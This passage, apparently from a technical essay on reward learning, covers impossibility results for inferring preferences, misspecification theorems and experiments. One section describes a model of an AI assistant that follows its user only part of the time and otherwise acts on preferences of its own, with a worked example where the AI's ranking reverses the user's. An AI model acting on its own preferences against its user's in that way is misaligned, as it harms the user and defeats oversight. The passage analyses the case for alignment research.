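Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a set of mathematical results. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their mistakes. A behavioural model is a guess about the planner. The observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, and looks for a pair that fits, meaning that

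p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Even Christiano's complete table therefore rules out no reward function.

This ambiguity is worse than the one from shaping and scaling, which remains even when the planner is known. Observing someone in other environments can remove most of the ambiguity from shaping and scaling, but it doesn't help here because the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment.

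Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, doesn't help rule out a planner that ignores the reward, even though such a planner may look contrived. Scientists use Occam's razor on a similar problem when they draw a curve through some points. Infinitely many curves fit, so they choose a simple one.

### Three simple explanations that fit perfectly

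Suppose Nora always picks a comedy after work and a documentary on her days off. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three explanations for this policy, or any other, each pairing a set of preferences with a way of turning preferences into choices.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She doesn't care what she watches |
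| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the film she picks in each situation, 0 for the other | She always gets exactly what she wants |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the film she picks in each situation, 0 for the other | She always gets what she wants least |

All three pairs predict every choice she will ever make, but they imply different ways to help her. An assistant using the indifferent pair could show her anything, one using the greedy pair would copy her choices, and one using the anti-greedy pair would offer a documentary after work and a comedy on her days off.

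None of the three is a sensible account of a person. The greedy pair implies that the person never makes mistakes, and the anti-greedy pair implies that everything they do is a mistake. But an observer who judges explanations only by fit and simplicity would rate all three highly.

### Why simplicity favours them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Write K for this length. Anyone who has a program for a pair (p, R) that fits can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a few more instructions. So

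K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small number. Anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into the indifferent pair by adding a few instructions to ignore the reward and set it to zero:

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + c

Together, these inequalities show that the indifferent pair is at most 2c longer than any other pair that fits, including the true one. The same reasoning works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

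The true pair is probably much longer, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The policy contains only the prices people would offer. A reasonable account of their preferences must also include how much of each price came from taste and how much from the digits, and those shares may differ between chocolate and wine.

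People also disagree about such judgements. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people gave different answers about what was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. We would expect less disagreement if the right division into preferences and mistakes followed simply from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the case is a conjecture. If it is right, a simplicity rule that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length would assign almost all the probability to explanations that nobody would accept.

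### Nora with her preferences reversed

Another pair causes trouble even if the conjecture is wrong. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then does whatever p would do. Giving −p the reversed reward −R reverses the sign twice, so the policy is the same as before:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The program for the new pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so favouring the simpler program can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

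Nora's original ten evenings show how this works with the Boltzmann formula. With β = 1, the best fit gave comedies an advantage of 0.85. Now set β = −1, which makes her more likely to pick an option the less she likes it, and suppose she prefers documentaries by 0.85. The advantage of comedies is then d = −0.85, and the probability that she picks one is

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(−1)(−0.85))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.85)) = 0.7

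This is the same 70% as before, so both versions of Nora give her record the same probability, and would even if it covered ten thousand evenings. An assistant that assumed the reversed version would fill her front page with documentaries. If she scrolled past them all to find a comedy, the reversed version would have predicted that too.

Researchers normally rule out the second version by requiring β to be positive. They assume this about Nora rather than learning it from her behaviour, although the assumption seems obviously right.

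### How far the simplicity argument reaches

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in a specially designed language, the true pair could have the shortest program, a single "0". Their results hold for languages they call reasonable, in which steps like applying a planner to a reward or adding a minus sign take few instructions.

In most uses of Occam's razor, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because the evidence eventually outweighs any fixed difference in description length. Here the choice matters however much data there is, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour. Someone might get the right answer by choosing a language that makes human preferences easy to describe, but that choice would itself be an assumption about people.

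Simplicity doesn't identify what a person wants, even if goals make her behaviour simpler to describe. A commuter whose usual road is closed will take a different route, and another if there is a flood. "She wants to get to work" explains all of these journeys more briefly than a list of turns, so the shortest program for her policy may contain something like a goal. But the indifferent planner can contain that whole program, goal included, while the official reward stays at zero. The true pair can therefore at best tie with the degenerate pairs for simplicity.

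Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the approach work either. Counting a program's running time need not penalise the greedy pair. Its planner would normally run the policy again for every action it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the reward function's code, recognise its form and run the policy just once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but one could still use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest, which allows the complexity to be divided between planner and reward in any proportion.

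### What the regret bound means

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a bound, from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, on how badly a machine could serve someone whose reward it doesn't know. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

Suppose an assistant must choose either a comedy or a documentary for Nora, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it chooses the comedy, its regret could be 2, the largest possible, because she might value comedies at −1 and documentaries at 1. If it tosses a coin to choose, its expected regret is at most 1. No policy can guarantee a lower expected regret, so the bound is exact in this example.

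The bound covers only the worst case, which may be unlikely. An observer who is 99% sure that Nora prefers comedies expects a regret of at most 0.02 from choosing one. Armstrong and Mindermann write that without assumptions about a person's rationality, attempts to optimise that person's reward are "essentially futile". That seems too strong, because beliefs about what people want would help even without any model of their mistakes. For example, a robot that knows few people want to be burned can avoid a lot of harm. But such beliefs have to come from somewhere other than the policy.

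The bound limits how much caution can achieve. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose that when several rewards fit the evidence equally well, a machine should choose whatever does best under the worst of them. This is sensible when the set of rewards is small. If the planner could be anything, the set contains every reward function, including, for any film the assistant might choose, one under which Nora hates it.

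### Looking inside the person

All these results assume that the observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show what more an observer could learn from how a person reaches a decision. In their example, a poker player holds a hand that loses only to one unlikely combination. Her opponent has been betting very confidently, and she matches the bet rather than give up the hand.

She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be trying to seduce her opponent by letting them win, and think, based on their confidence, that they hold the one combination that beats her. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and she is acting rationally under both.

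If the player were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and match the bet if the chance was above one half. The other would estimate it from her opponent's behaviour and match the bet if the chance was below one half. Reading the code would settle what she wants, provided that a variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

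A complete scan of Nora's brain wouldn't come with labelled variables, so someone would still have to decide which parts counted as preferences. The parts may not even be separate. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) notes that the moral preference for purity reuses some of the machinery of disgust, and argues that the anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste. Knowing the brain's internal structure can rule out some explanations that fit the behaviour, but we also need assumptions about what that structure means.

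### Assumptions that people share

Still, people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The participants who watched a diner stop at a doughnut shop readily recognised temptation. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't deduce what ought to be from facts about what is.

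Some of these assumptions are weak. For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the reversed version of Nora. It doesn't rule out the greedy pair, under which she always gets what she wants, so we need more assumptions.

Armstrong's 2020 essay describes an optimistic scenario in which programmers label a few examples, such as marking a case of anchoring as a bias. A learning algorithm generalises from these labels and can then learn much more about preferences from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. Without the labels, all that writing is only more behaviour to predict. A politician's speech, for example, shows which words the politician chose, but it is evidence of their preferences only if we assume something about their honesty. The same applies to anything people say about their own wants.

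In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that a few labelled examples can't separate them. The algorithm forms categories that fit those examples but are wrong in other cases. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories themselves would be poorly defined.

Horter and colleagues used a language model to spot biased ratings, and their results give some support to each scenario. The model spotted most types of bias, which suggests that written human knowledge contains usable judgements about mistakes. But it failed on a few types, even though every question had a correct answer. What counts as a mistake is much less clear when someone chooses a film.

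### Learning mistakes from tasks with known rewards

Another way to supply the missing assumption is to watch people in tasks where their goal is already known. If a chess player is trying to win, an observer can learn from their losing moves how they plan, and use this to help infer their goals elsewhere.

In 2019 Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people walking through small mazes with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. There were six kinds of walker: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, naive hyperbolic discounters and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. They simulated each kind with and without Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all.

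The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner, using 7,000 walks with known rewards. For another 1,000 walks with unknown rewards, they kept the planner fixed and adjusted the reward until the planner's predictions matched the walk. They then measured how much true reward someone would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred reward. Averaged over all twelve walkers, this was 89.5% of the maximum. Networks trained to model the walkers as Boltzmann or optimal achieved 79.7% and 67.0%, respectively.

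A second method did not need known rewards. It assumed that people are close to optimal, so it first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. This achieved about 86%. Without the initial imitation training, it achieved almost nothing, which is consistent with the impossibility result.

The results for the optimal walker illustrate Christiano's point about accuracy particularly well. Shah and colleagues also moved the walls of the maze and measured how well each method then predicted the walker's actions.

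| Method | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning formula, assumed in advance | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that inferred a nearly perfect reward had the worst predictions. Its low score in the top row may partly reflect ties, because several actions are often equally good and a method can't predict which one the walker will take. Even so, anyone who selected a method by its predictions would have chosen one that inferred a worthless reward.

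Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact formula with an imprecise neural network. This is true of the six walkers without noise, where the exact formula always did better even though it was slightly wrong for most of them. However, it scored less than 10% for two of the noisy walkers and averaged only 71.9% over all twelve. The learned planner was less precise but much safer when the observer didn't know what kind of person it was watching.

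*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) removes the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples of behaviour with known rewards. On the 2019 mazes, this matched or beat the method with a learned planner for every kind of walker, and came close to the maximum.

It also worked for simulated robot arms. In one task the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a target, but the demonstrations showed an arm reaching towards the target without picking anything up. A new arm trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Three standard methods for learning from demonstrations made no progress.

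Other demonstrations pointed to the wrong place, sometimes to the mirror image of the target. The method could still infer good rewards, because it had learned from its training examples how the wrong place related to the right one. It would also work on the reversed version of Nora if it had first been trained on enough people like her whose preferences were known.

Learning from known rewards takes a lot of data, though. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. The method also requires people to behave in new tasks as they did in the training tasks, and Shah and colleagues' method likewise assumes that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. Both assume stability across settings, but of mistakes instead of preferences. Shah and colleagues call this assumption very strong, since people may well have different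 biases in different kinds of task.

Calling a reward "known" is a normative assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a player who is serving and gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. With this reward fixed, and some restrictions on what the server might believe, the server's choices reveal what the server believes. The assumed reward is reasonable for a professional in a tournament, but a parent playing against a small child may be trying to lose.

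Behaviour doesn't always reveal what an agent believes, even when its reward is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for AI systems that choose optimally and correctly predict the effects of their decisions in familiar conditions. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two different beliefs about how the disease works fit everything the AI has observed, but they favour different treatments for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug, so nobody could tell from its past choices which treatment it would give those patients. One remedy is to ask the agent about its beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) collects language models' stated beliefs as well as their choices, in order to separate factual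 errors from preferences that differ from what people intended.

### Separating an AI's preferences from its user's

People increasingly let AI systems choose for them, which raises a similar problem of separating two causes of the same behaviour. If Nora's assistant picks her films, its choices may reflect her tastes, its own, or a mixture. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) shows that the two sets of tastes can often be separated, because its model specifies in advance how they combine.

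In this "Luce Alignment Model", the AI follows the human's preferences with probability α and its own with probability 1 − α. When it chooses option x from a set S, the probability is

P_AI(x, S) = α · u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) · v(x)/v(S)

Here u(x) is the weight of option x in the human's choices, v(x) is its weight in the AI's own choices, and u(S) and v(S) are the sums of these weights over the options in S. This is the logit formula with u in place of e^(βu). The parameter α measures compliance, and the similarity of u and v measures alignment.

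Suleymanov gives an example with three options, where the human's choices are known as well as the AI's.

| | x, y and z available | x and y available |
|---|---|---|
| Human picks x | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Human picks y | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| AI picks x | 1/3 | 7/15 |
| AI picks y | 1/3 | 8/15 |

The human picks x and y in the ratio 3:2 whether or not z is available, as the logit formula requires. The AI's ratio changes from 1:1 to 7:8 when z is removed. No single set of weights can produce this change, so the AI must be mixing two sets.

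To find α, subtract α times the human's probabilities from the AI's. What remains comes from the AI's own preferences, so x and y must be in the same ratio in both columns:

(1/3 − α/2) / (1/3 − α/3) = (7/15 − 3α/5) / (8/15 − 2α/5)

The solution is α = 1/2, which means the AI follows its user half the time. Both sides then equal 1/2, so the AI gives y twice the weight of x. The same subtraction for z gives the AI weights of 1, 2 and 3 for x, y and z. The user's weights are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so the AI's ranking is the reverse of the user's.

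If the AI's choices always match the human's, its preferences can't be separated from its obedience. It may share the human's preferences, or it may have different ones and be perfectly obedient. Suleymanov notes that a small drop in obedience does little harm if the preferences are shared, but could do a lot if they differ.

An analyst who sees only the AI's choices can usually still recover both sets of weights when there are at least four options. The analyst cannot tell which set belongs to the human and which to the AI, because swapping u with v and α with 1 − α leaves every probability unchanged. They can measure how far the human and the AI disagree, but they can tell which of the two prefers comedies only if they assume that the AI complies more than half the time.

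Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, meaning any way of turning preferences into behaviour. Suleymanov allows only a mixture of two logit formulas with a constant α, and choices from different sets of options are then enough to separate the two formulas. Calculating α this way could give the wrong value if the AI deferred to its user more on some evenings than on others.

The model also treats the human's choices as their true preferences. If Nora picks films she regrets, those films get a high weight in u, and an assistant that copies her choices counts as perfectly aligned.

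## How wrong can the model of the human be before the inference fails?

We can't infer both preferences and mistakes from behaviour alone, so every method has to assume a model of how people behave, and no such model is exactly right. Some errors in the model do a lot of harm, as when an observer who left out impatience became sure that Alice didn't care about her paper. Others do none, and for the standard models of inverse reinforcement learning, theorems now distinguish the harmful errors from the harmless ones.

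### One model for the person, another for the observer

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two functions. The function g turns the person's true reward R* into the policy the person really follows. The function f is the behavioural model that the observer assumes. The observer sees the whole policy, as if from unlimited data, and finds a reward R_H that would have produced it under the assumed model:

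f(R_H) = g(R*)

If f and g differ, the model is misspecified. The inference still succeeds if R_H is close enough to R*, whatever R* is. Skalse and Abate use two standards for "close enough". The weaker requires R_H and R* to have the same best policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The weaker standard is enough for an assistant that can always carry out a best policy, but an assistant that may have to choose among worse policies needs the stricter one.

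Like the methods it analyses, the framework assumes that preferences are stable over time.

### Which errors are harmless

Boltzmann inference correctly identifies the best policies as long as the person's best actions are also their most likely ones in every situation. The other actions can have any probabilities above zero. Suppose Nora likes comedies best, then documentaries, then thrillers, but thrillers have eye-catching posters, so she picks comedies 60% of the time, thrillers 30% and documentaries 10%. The observer will correctly infer that she likes comedies best but wrongly infer that she prefers thrillers to documentaries. The error matters only when the service has no comedies to offer.

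The observer can misjudge the noise level β by any amount and still recover the full ranking, even if β depends on what the person wants. The observer cannot be wrong about any other part of the model.

An observer who assumes Nora behaves perfectly takes whatever she does to be best, so a single habitual mistake makes the observer infer the wrong best policy. Even if she is perfect, the observer can't learn her full ranking, because her choices never show how she ranks the options she rejects.

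Maximum causal entropy, like the Boltzmann model, preserves the full ranking if only the noise level is wrong. But unlike the Boltzmann model, it gives extra value to having many options. Suppose one choice tonight leaves Nora a single film tomorrow, worth 1, and another leaves her ten films worth 0.5 each. With β = 1 and no discounting, these choices are worth 1 and 0.5 under the Boltzmann model, but 1 and ln(10e^0.5), or about 2.8, under maximum causal entropy. Someone who follows maximum causal entropy picks the ten films 86% of the time, and an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model will conclude that those films are better.

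### A wrong discount factor

None of the standard models guarantees that the inference will work if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities for each action's outcomes. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising, since researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily.

Nora's two evenings are an example of this. A comedy is worth 1 to her, episode one of the series 0, and episode two 3. Suppose her real discount factor is 0.8 but the observer assumes 0.9. On the first evening, starting the series is worth 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to her, and choosing a comedy is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. An observer who knows that β = 1 can correctly infer from her choices that starting the series is 0.6 better, and that episode two is 2 better than a comedy on the second evening.

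Suppose the observer also knows that a comedy is worth 1 to her when she hasn't seen episode one. At a discount factor of 0.9, a comedy on the first evening then has a value of 1.9, so starting the series must have a value of 2.5. Any reward fits if

(episode one) + 0.9 × (episode two) = 2.5

and episode two is worth 2 more than a comedy that evening. Here are two that do.

| | True reward | Inferred reward A | Inferred reward B |
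|---|---|---|---|
| Episode one | 0 | −0.2 | −4.7 |
| Episode two | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Comedy, after seeing episode one | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Value of starting the series, at 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

At Nora's real discount factor, a comedy on the first evening has a value of 1.8. Under reward B she should therefore skip the series, which is the wrong policy for her, yet none of her behaviour is evidence against B. The two inferred rewards differ only by potential shaping. Reward B adds 5 to the reward for every option on the second evening if she has seen episode one, and subtracts 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the reward for episode one. These changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.8.

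A smaller error doesn't remove the problem. If the observer assumed 0.81, the best policy would still change for rewards in which episode two is worth 62 or more. Such rewards are implausible, but the theorem allows them.

### How large the errors can be

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate replace the two pass-or-fail standards with a distance between rewards. They remove any differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, then rescale both rewards to the same size and compare them. The distance ranges from 0, when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so an inference with an error of 0.5 is roughly as good as a random guess.

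If the observer is wrong about the discount factor by any amount, or about what actions lead to, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5. Skalse and Abate's example is a game on a slippery grid, where pressing "right" moves the player straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One player might get 1 point for each of these moves. Another might lose 1 point for moving straight right and get 2 for each diagonal. Pressing "right" is worth 1 point on average to both, so they play the same way. An observer who thinks the grid isn't slippery therefore can't tell whether a player wants to move straight right or to avoid moving straight right.

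They also prove, more generally, that if behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, as it does in both the Boltzmann and the maximum causal entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce an error close to 1. Suppose Nora's advantage for comedies is only 0.01, so she picks them 50.25% of the time. If some quirk lowers this to 49.75%, the observer infers an advantage of −0.01, which reverses her ranking.

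This result is less worrying than it sounds, because someone who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing when an assistant gets her ranking backwards. The distance doesn't reflect this because it rescales every reward to the same size. The discount result is more serious, since an assistant that relied on reward B would steer Nora away from the series and leave her 0.6 worse off.

All of this assumes that people discount at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for models that use hyperbolic discounting, but the two evenings already show what can happen when the observer wrongly assumes a constant rate. If Nora discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.25, tomorrow's reward counts for 1/1.25 = 0.8 of its value. She would make the same choices as before, and an observer who assumed a constant factor of 0.9 could again infer reward B. With a third evening,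 no constant factor matches all her weights. Hyperbolic discounting gives that evening a weight of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, while a constant factor of 0.8 gives it 0.64.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward by a few unknown numbers, such as the value of reaching a goal, and measure error as the squared distance between the inferred and true numbers.

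Hong and colleagues begin with a case in which inference fails badly. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer sees only one pick, which is 1. The observer assumes that people who like high numbers tend to pick high ones. This person likes low numbers but hugely overrates a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour is almost exactly what the observer's model predicts for someone who likes low numbers, yet the observer infers that the person likes high ones. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, such a case exists for any set of observations. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the observer sees.

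Under two assumptions, they prove that the error can't be much larger than the flaw in the model:

average of (inferred − true)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the person's real ones. It is averaged over the situations the person actually encounters.

The first assumption is that exactly one reward fits the behaviour best. The second is strong log-concavity, which means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the unknown reward, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. This must hold for both the assumed model and the real person. Roughly, it means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further won't make them switch back.

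Suppose Nora's advantage for comedies is 1 and her β is 0.9, but the observer assumes β is 1. She picks comedies 71.1% of the time instead of the 73.1% the model predicts, so D is about 0.001, and the observer infers an advantage of 0.9. If we know her advantage lies between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045. The bound then allows an error of up to 0.21, and the actual error is 0.1.

The second assumption can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Ordinary lapses can violate it too. If Nora chooses between two films at random one evening in ten, she will watch each at least 5% of the time, however much she dislikes it. So the curve levels off for films she strongly dislikes, and it must bend upwards to do so.

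The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a wrong discount factor, they show that D is at most

2 × n × R_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where n is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the real and assumed discount factors. This is proportional to the error, as promised. But with two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it allows D to be as high as 200, about 200,000 times its value in the example with Nora's β.

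Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In three simulated grids, a person could walk past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer place worth less, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal. The simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or were too short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the observer's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft and the observer has to infer where the landing pad is. The simulated players misjudged the craft's sideways acceleration or were still learning the game.

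They then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. People tended not to allow enough for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the imitation of real players. As the model became more accurate, so did the inferred position of the pad. This is a rather easy case, because the mixing moves the model straight towards the correct one. Correcting one bias while leaving another in place is not guaranteed to improve the inference.

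### Why the two sets of results differ

The theorems don't contradict each other, partly because they use different measures of error. If the observer infers an advantage of 0.9 instead of 1, Hong and colleagues count an error, but Skalse and Abate count none because the ranking is unchanged. If the observer infers −0.01 instead of 0.01, Hong and colleagues count a tiny error, but Skalse and Abate count the largest possible one because the ranking is reversed.

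The more important difference is the assumption that only one reward fits. In the example of the two evenings, suppose the observer assumes that a comedy is worth 1 whatever Nora watched the night before. This rules out reward B and leaves only reward A, which is wrong only in valuing episode one at −0.2 instead of 0. If the observer had assumed a discount factor of 0.81, that error would have been 0.02. With only one reward left, the error shrinks in proportion to the flaw in the model, as in Hong and colleagues' bound.

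Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards can make the inference work. For example, if only one step in the task earns a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. But they object that in most real cases several rewards fit the behaviour, and that a restriction helps only if it doesn't exclude the true reward. The assumption about comedies would exclude the true reward if Nora hated to leave a series unfinished.

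In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer knew everything about the reward except one number. It therefore seems safe to use a slightly wrong model of the human when we already know the form of the preferences, as we do for landing a spacecraft, but we rarely know this about the things people care about most.

### Wrong about the options

An observer may understand how someone chooses but be wrong about which options they were choosing from, as with the driver who didn't know there were any back roads. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) tested which errors of this kind matter by simulating people who demonstrated routes across a grid with patches of lava. They compared how well a robot did when it assumed the wrong set of options with how well it did when it assumed the right one.

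When the person's best route was in both the real set and the assumed set, the errors made almost no difference on average. The robot lost 0.04 points when its set left out real options and gained 0.04 when it added imaginary ones. These figures are equal and opposite because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one error into the other. When the best route was one the person couldn't have shown, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's set included all the person's real options and 2.06 if it left some out. The largest loss was 24.7, but at least half the errors in every group caused no loss.

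The largest losses occurred when the person chose the least bad of several poor options and the robot compared it only with better ones. Suppose Nora likes comedies best, then documentaries, then war films, and horror least. One evening the service offers only a war film and a horror film, and she picks the war film. If the robot assumes her options were the war film, a comedy and a documentary, her choice seems to show that she likes war films best. If the robot's list also includes the horror film, it can at least correctly infer that she prefers war films to horror. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that robots err on the side of assuming too many options.

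One test used a more realistic bias. The simulated person took "goal" to mean the end of the journey, so she considered only routes that finished there, although a different route would have avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed she had considered that route and rejected it, and lost 0.67 points as a result. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and in the main tests the researchers drew the sets of options at random, so the averages don't measure how often real observers make each kind of error.

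### Acting safely when several rewards fit

Under the cautious rule that Lazzati and Metelli propose, an assistant picks the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. Suppose it has narrowed Nora's reward down to A or B, and has since learned that her real discount factor is 0.8. Recommending the series loses nothing under A and 0.1 under B, while recommending a comedy loses 0.4 under A and nothing under B. The assistant should therefore recommend the series, which in this case is the right choice.

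One algorithm estimates only how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. In a test, a simulated driver who valued three kinds of object along a road preferred keeping right to keeping left by 0.39. Six pieces of evidence, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, fitted a range of rewards that put this preference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking any reward that fits the evidence, as most methods do, could have produced an error of up to 1.64.

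Halving the worst error is useful, but the range still includes both positive and negative numbers, so the evidence doesn't show which side of the road the driver prefers. The algorithm reports the 0.82, so the user can see that they need more evidence before relying on the answer.

The guarantee also requires the true reward to be among those that fit, and a wrong behavioural model can exclude it. Lazzati and Metelli's method offers some protection, because the user can assume that a demonstration is within some margin of the best rather than exactly the best. A wider margin allows for worse mistakes, but more rewards then fit, so the answer is less precise.

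### Making people fit the model

Researchers can try to make people behave more like the model instead of improving the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with people who compared pairs of short routes that a delivery vehicle drove in a simple game.

Their main experiments concern two models of how people make such comparisons. In the usual one, people prefer the route that earns more points in the part they are shown. In the other, they prefer the route whose moves involve less regret. The two models make different predictions about a vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from its destination, because the coin earns a point but the move is a mistake.

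The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen model.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards points earned | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's score under the model | 39 to 43 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | Clear shift (p < 0.01) |
| Training people to use the model | 10 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | Clear shift (p < 0.01) |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 10 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | No shift |
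| Changing the question | 9 | Small shift (p < 0.05) | No significant shift |

Showing the scores is only a proof of concept, since nobody could calculate them without already knowing the reward. Changing the question is the easiest method in practice. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to steer people towards a third model significantly shifted their answers towards regret instead. These results show that such influence is possible, but they are weak evidence of its size because most groups had nine or ten people.

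More conformity didn't always lead to a better reward function. People trained to count points followed that model much more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to good driving less often than those learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the point-counting model, under which the trained people's answers weren't enough to identify the reward. They also found that untrained people fitted the regret model better than people trained to count points fitted the point-counting model in a new game. When people already follow one model fairly well, switching to that model seems easier than retraining them.

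A more basic objection is that the intervention may alter the preference it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people turn their rewards into answers. But they told participants how many points everything in the game was worth, so the training had no personal tastes to change. The experiments therefore can't show whether the method would leave real preferences unchanged.

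If the streaming service asked Nora which of two films was the better decision instead of which she preferred, she might name the documentary because she thinks she ought to watch it. Her answer would then depend on the wording, so her preferences wouldn't be stable across descriptions. If weeks of training taught her to judge all films this way, she might start to want documentaries, and the service would have changed the taste it was trying to learn.

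## How stable are people's preferences?

Nora might answer differently if we asked her which film is the better decision instead of which one she prefers. Many people's answers also shift with a simpler change of question. When psychologists ask them to choose between two bets, they pick one, but when then asked to price each bet, they put the higher price on the other.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

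In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of bets with nearly the same average payout. One bet in each pair was safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for if they owned it.

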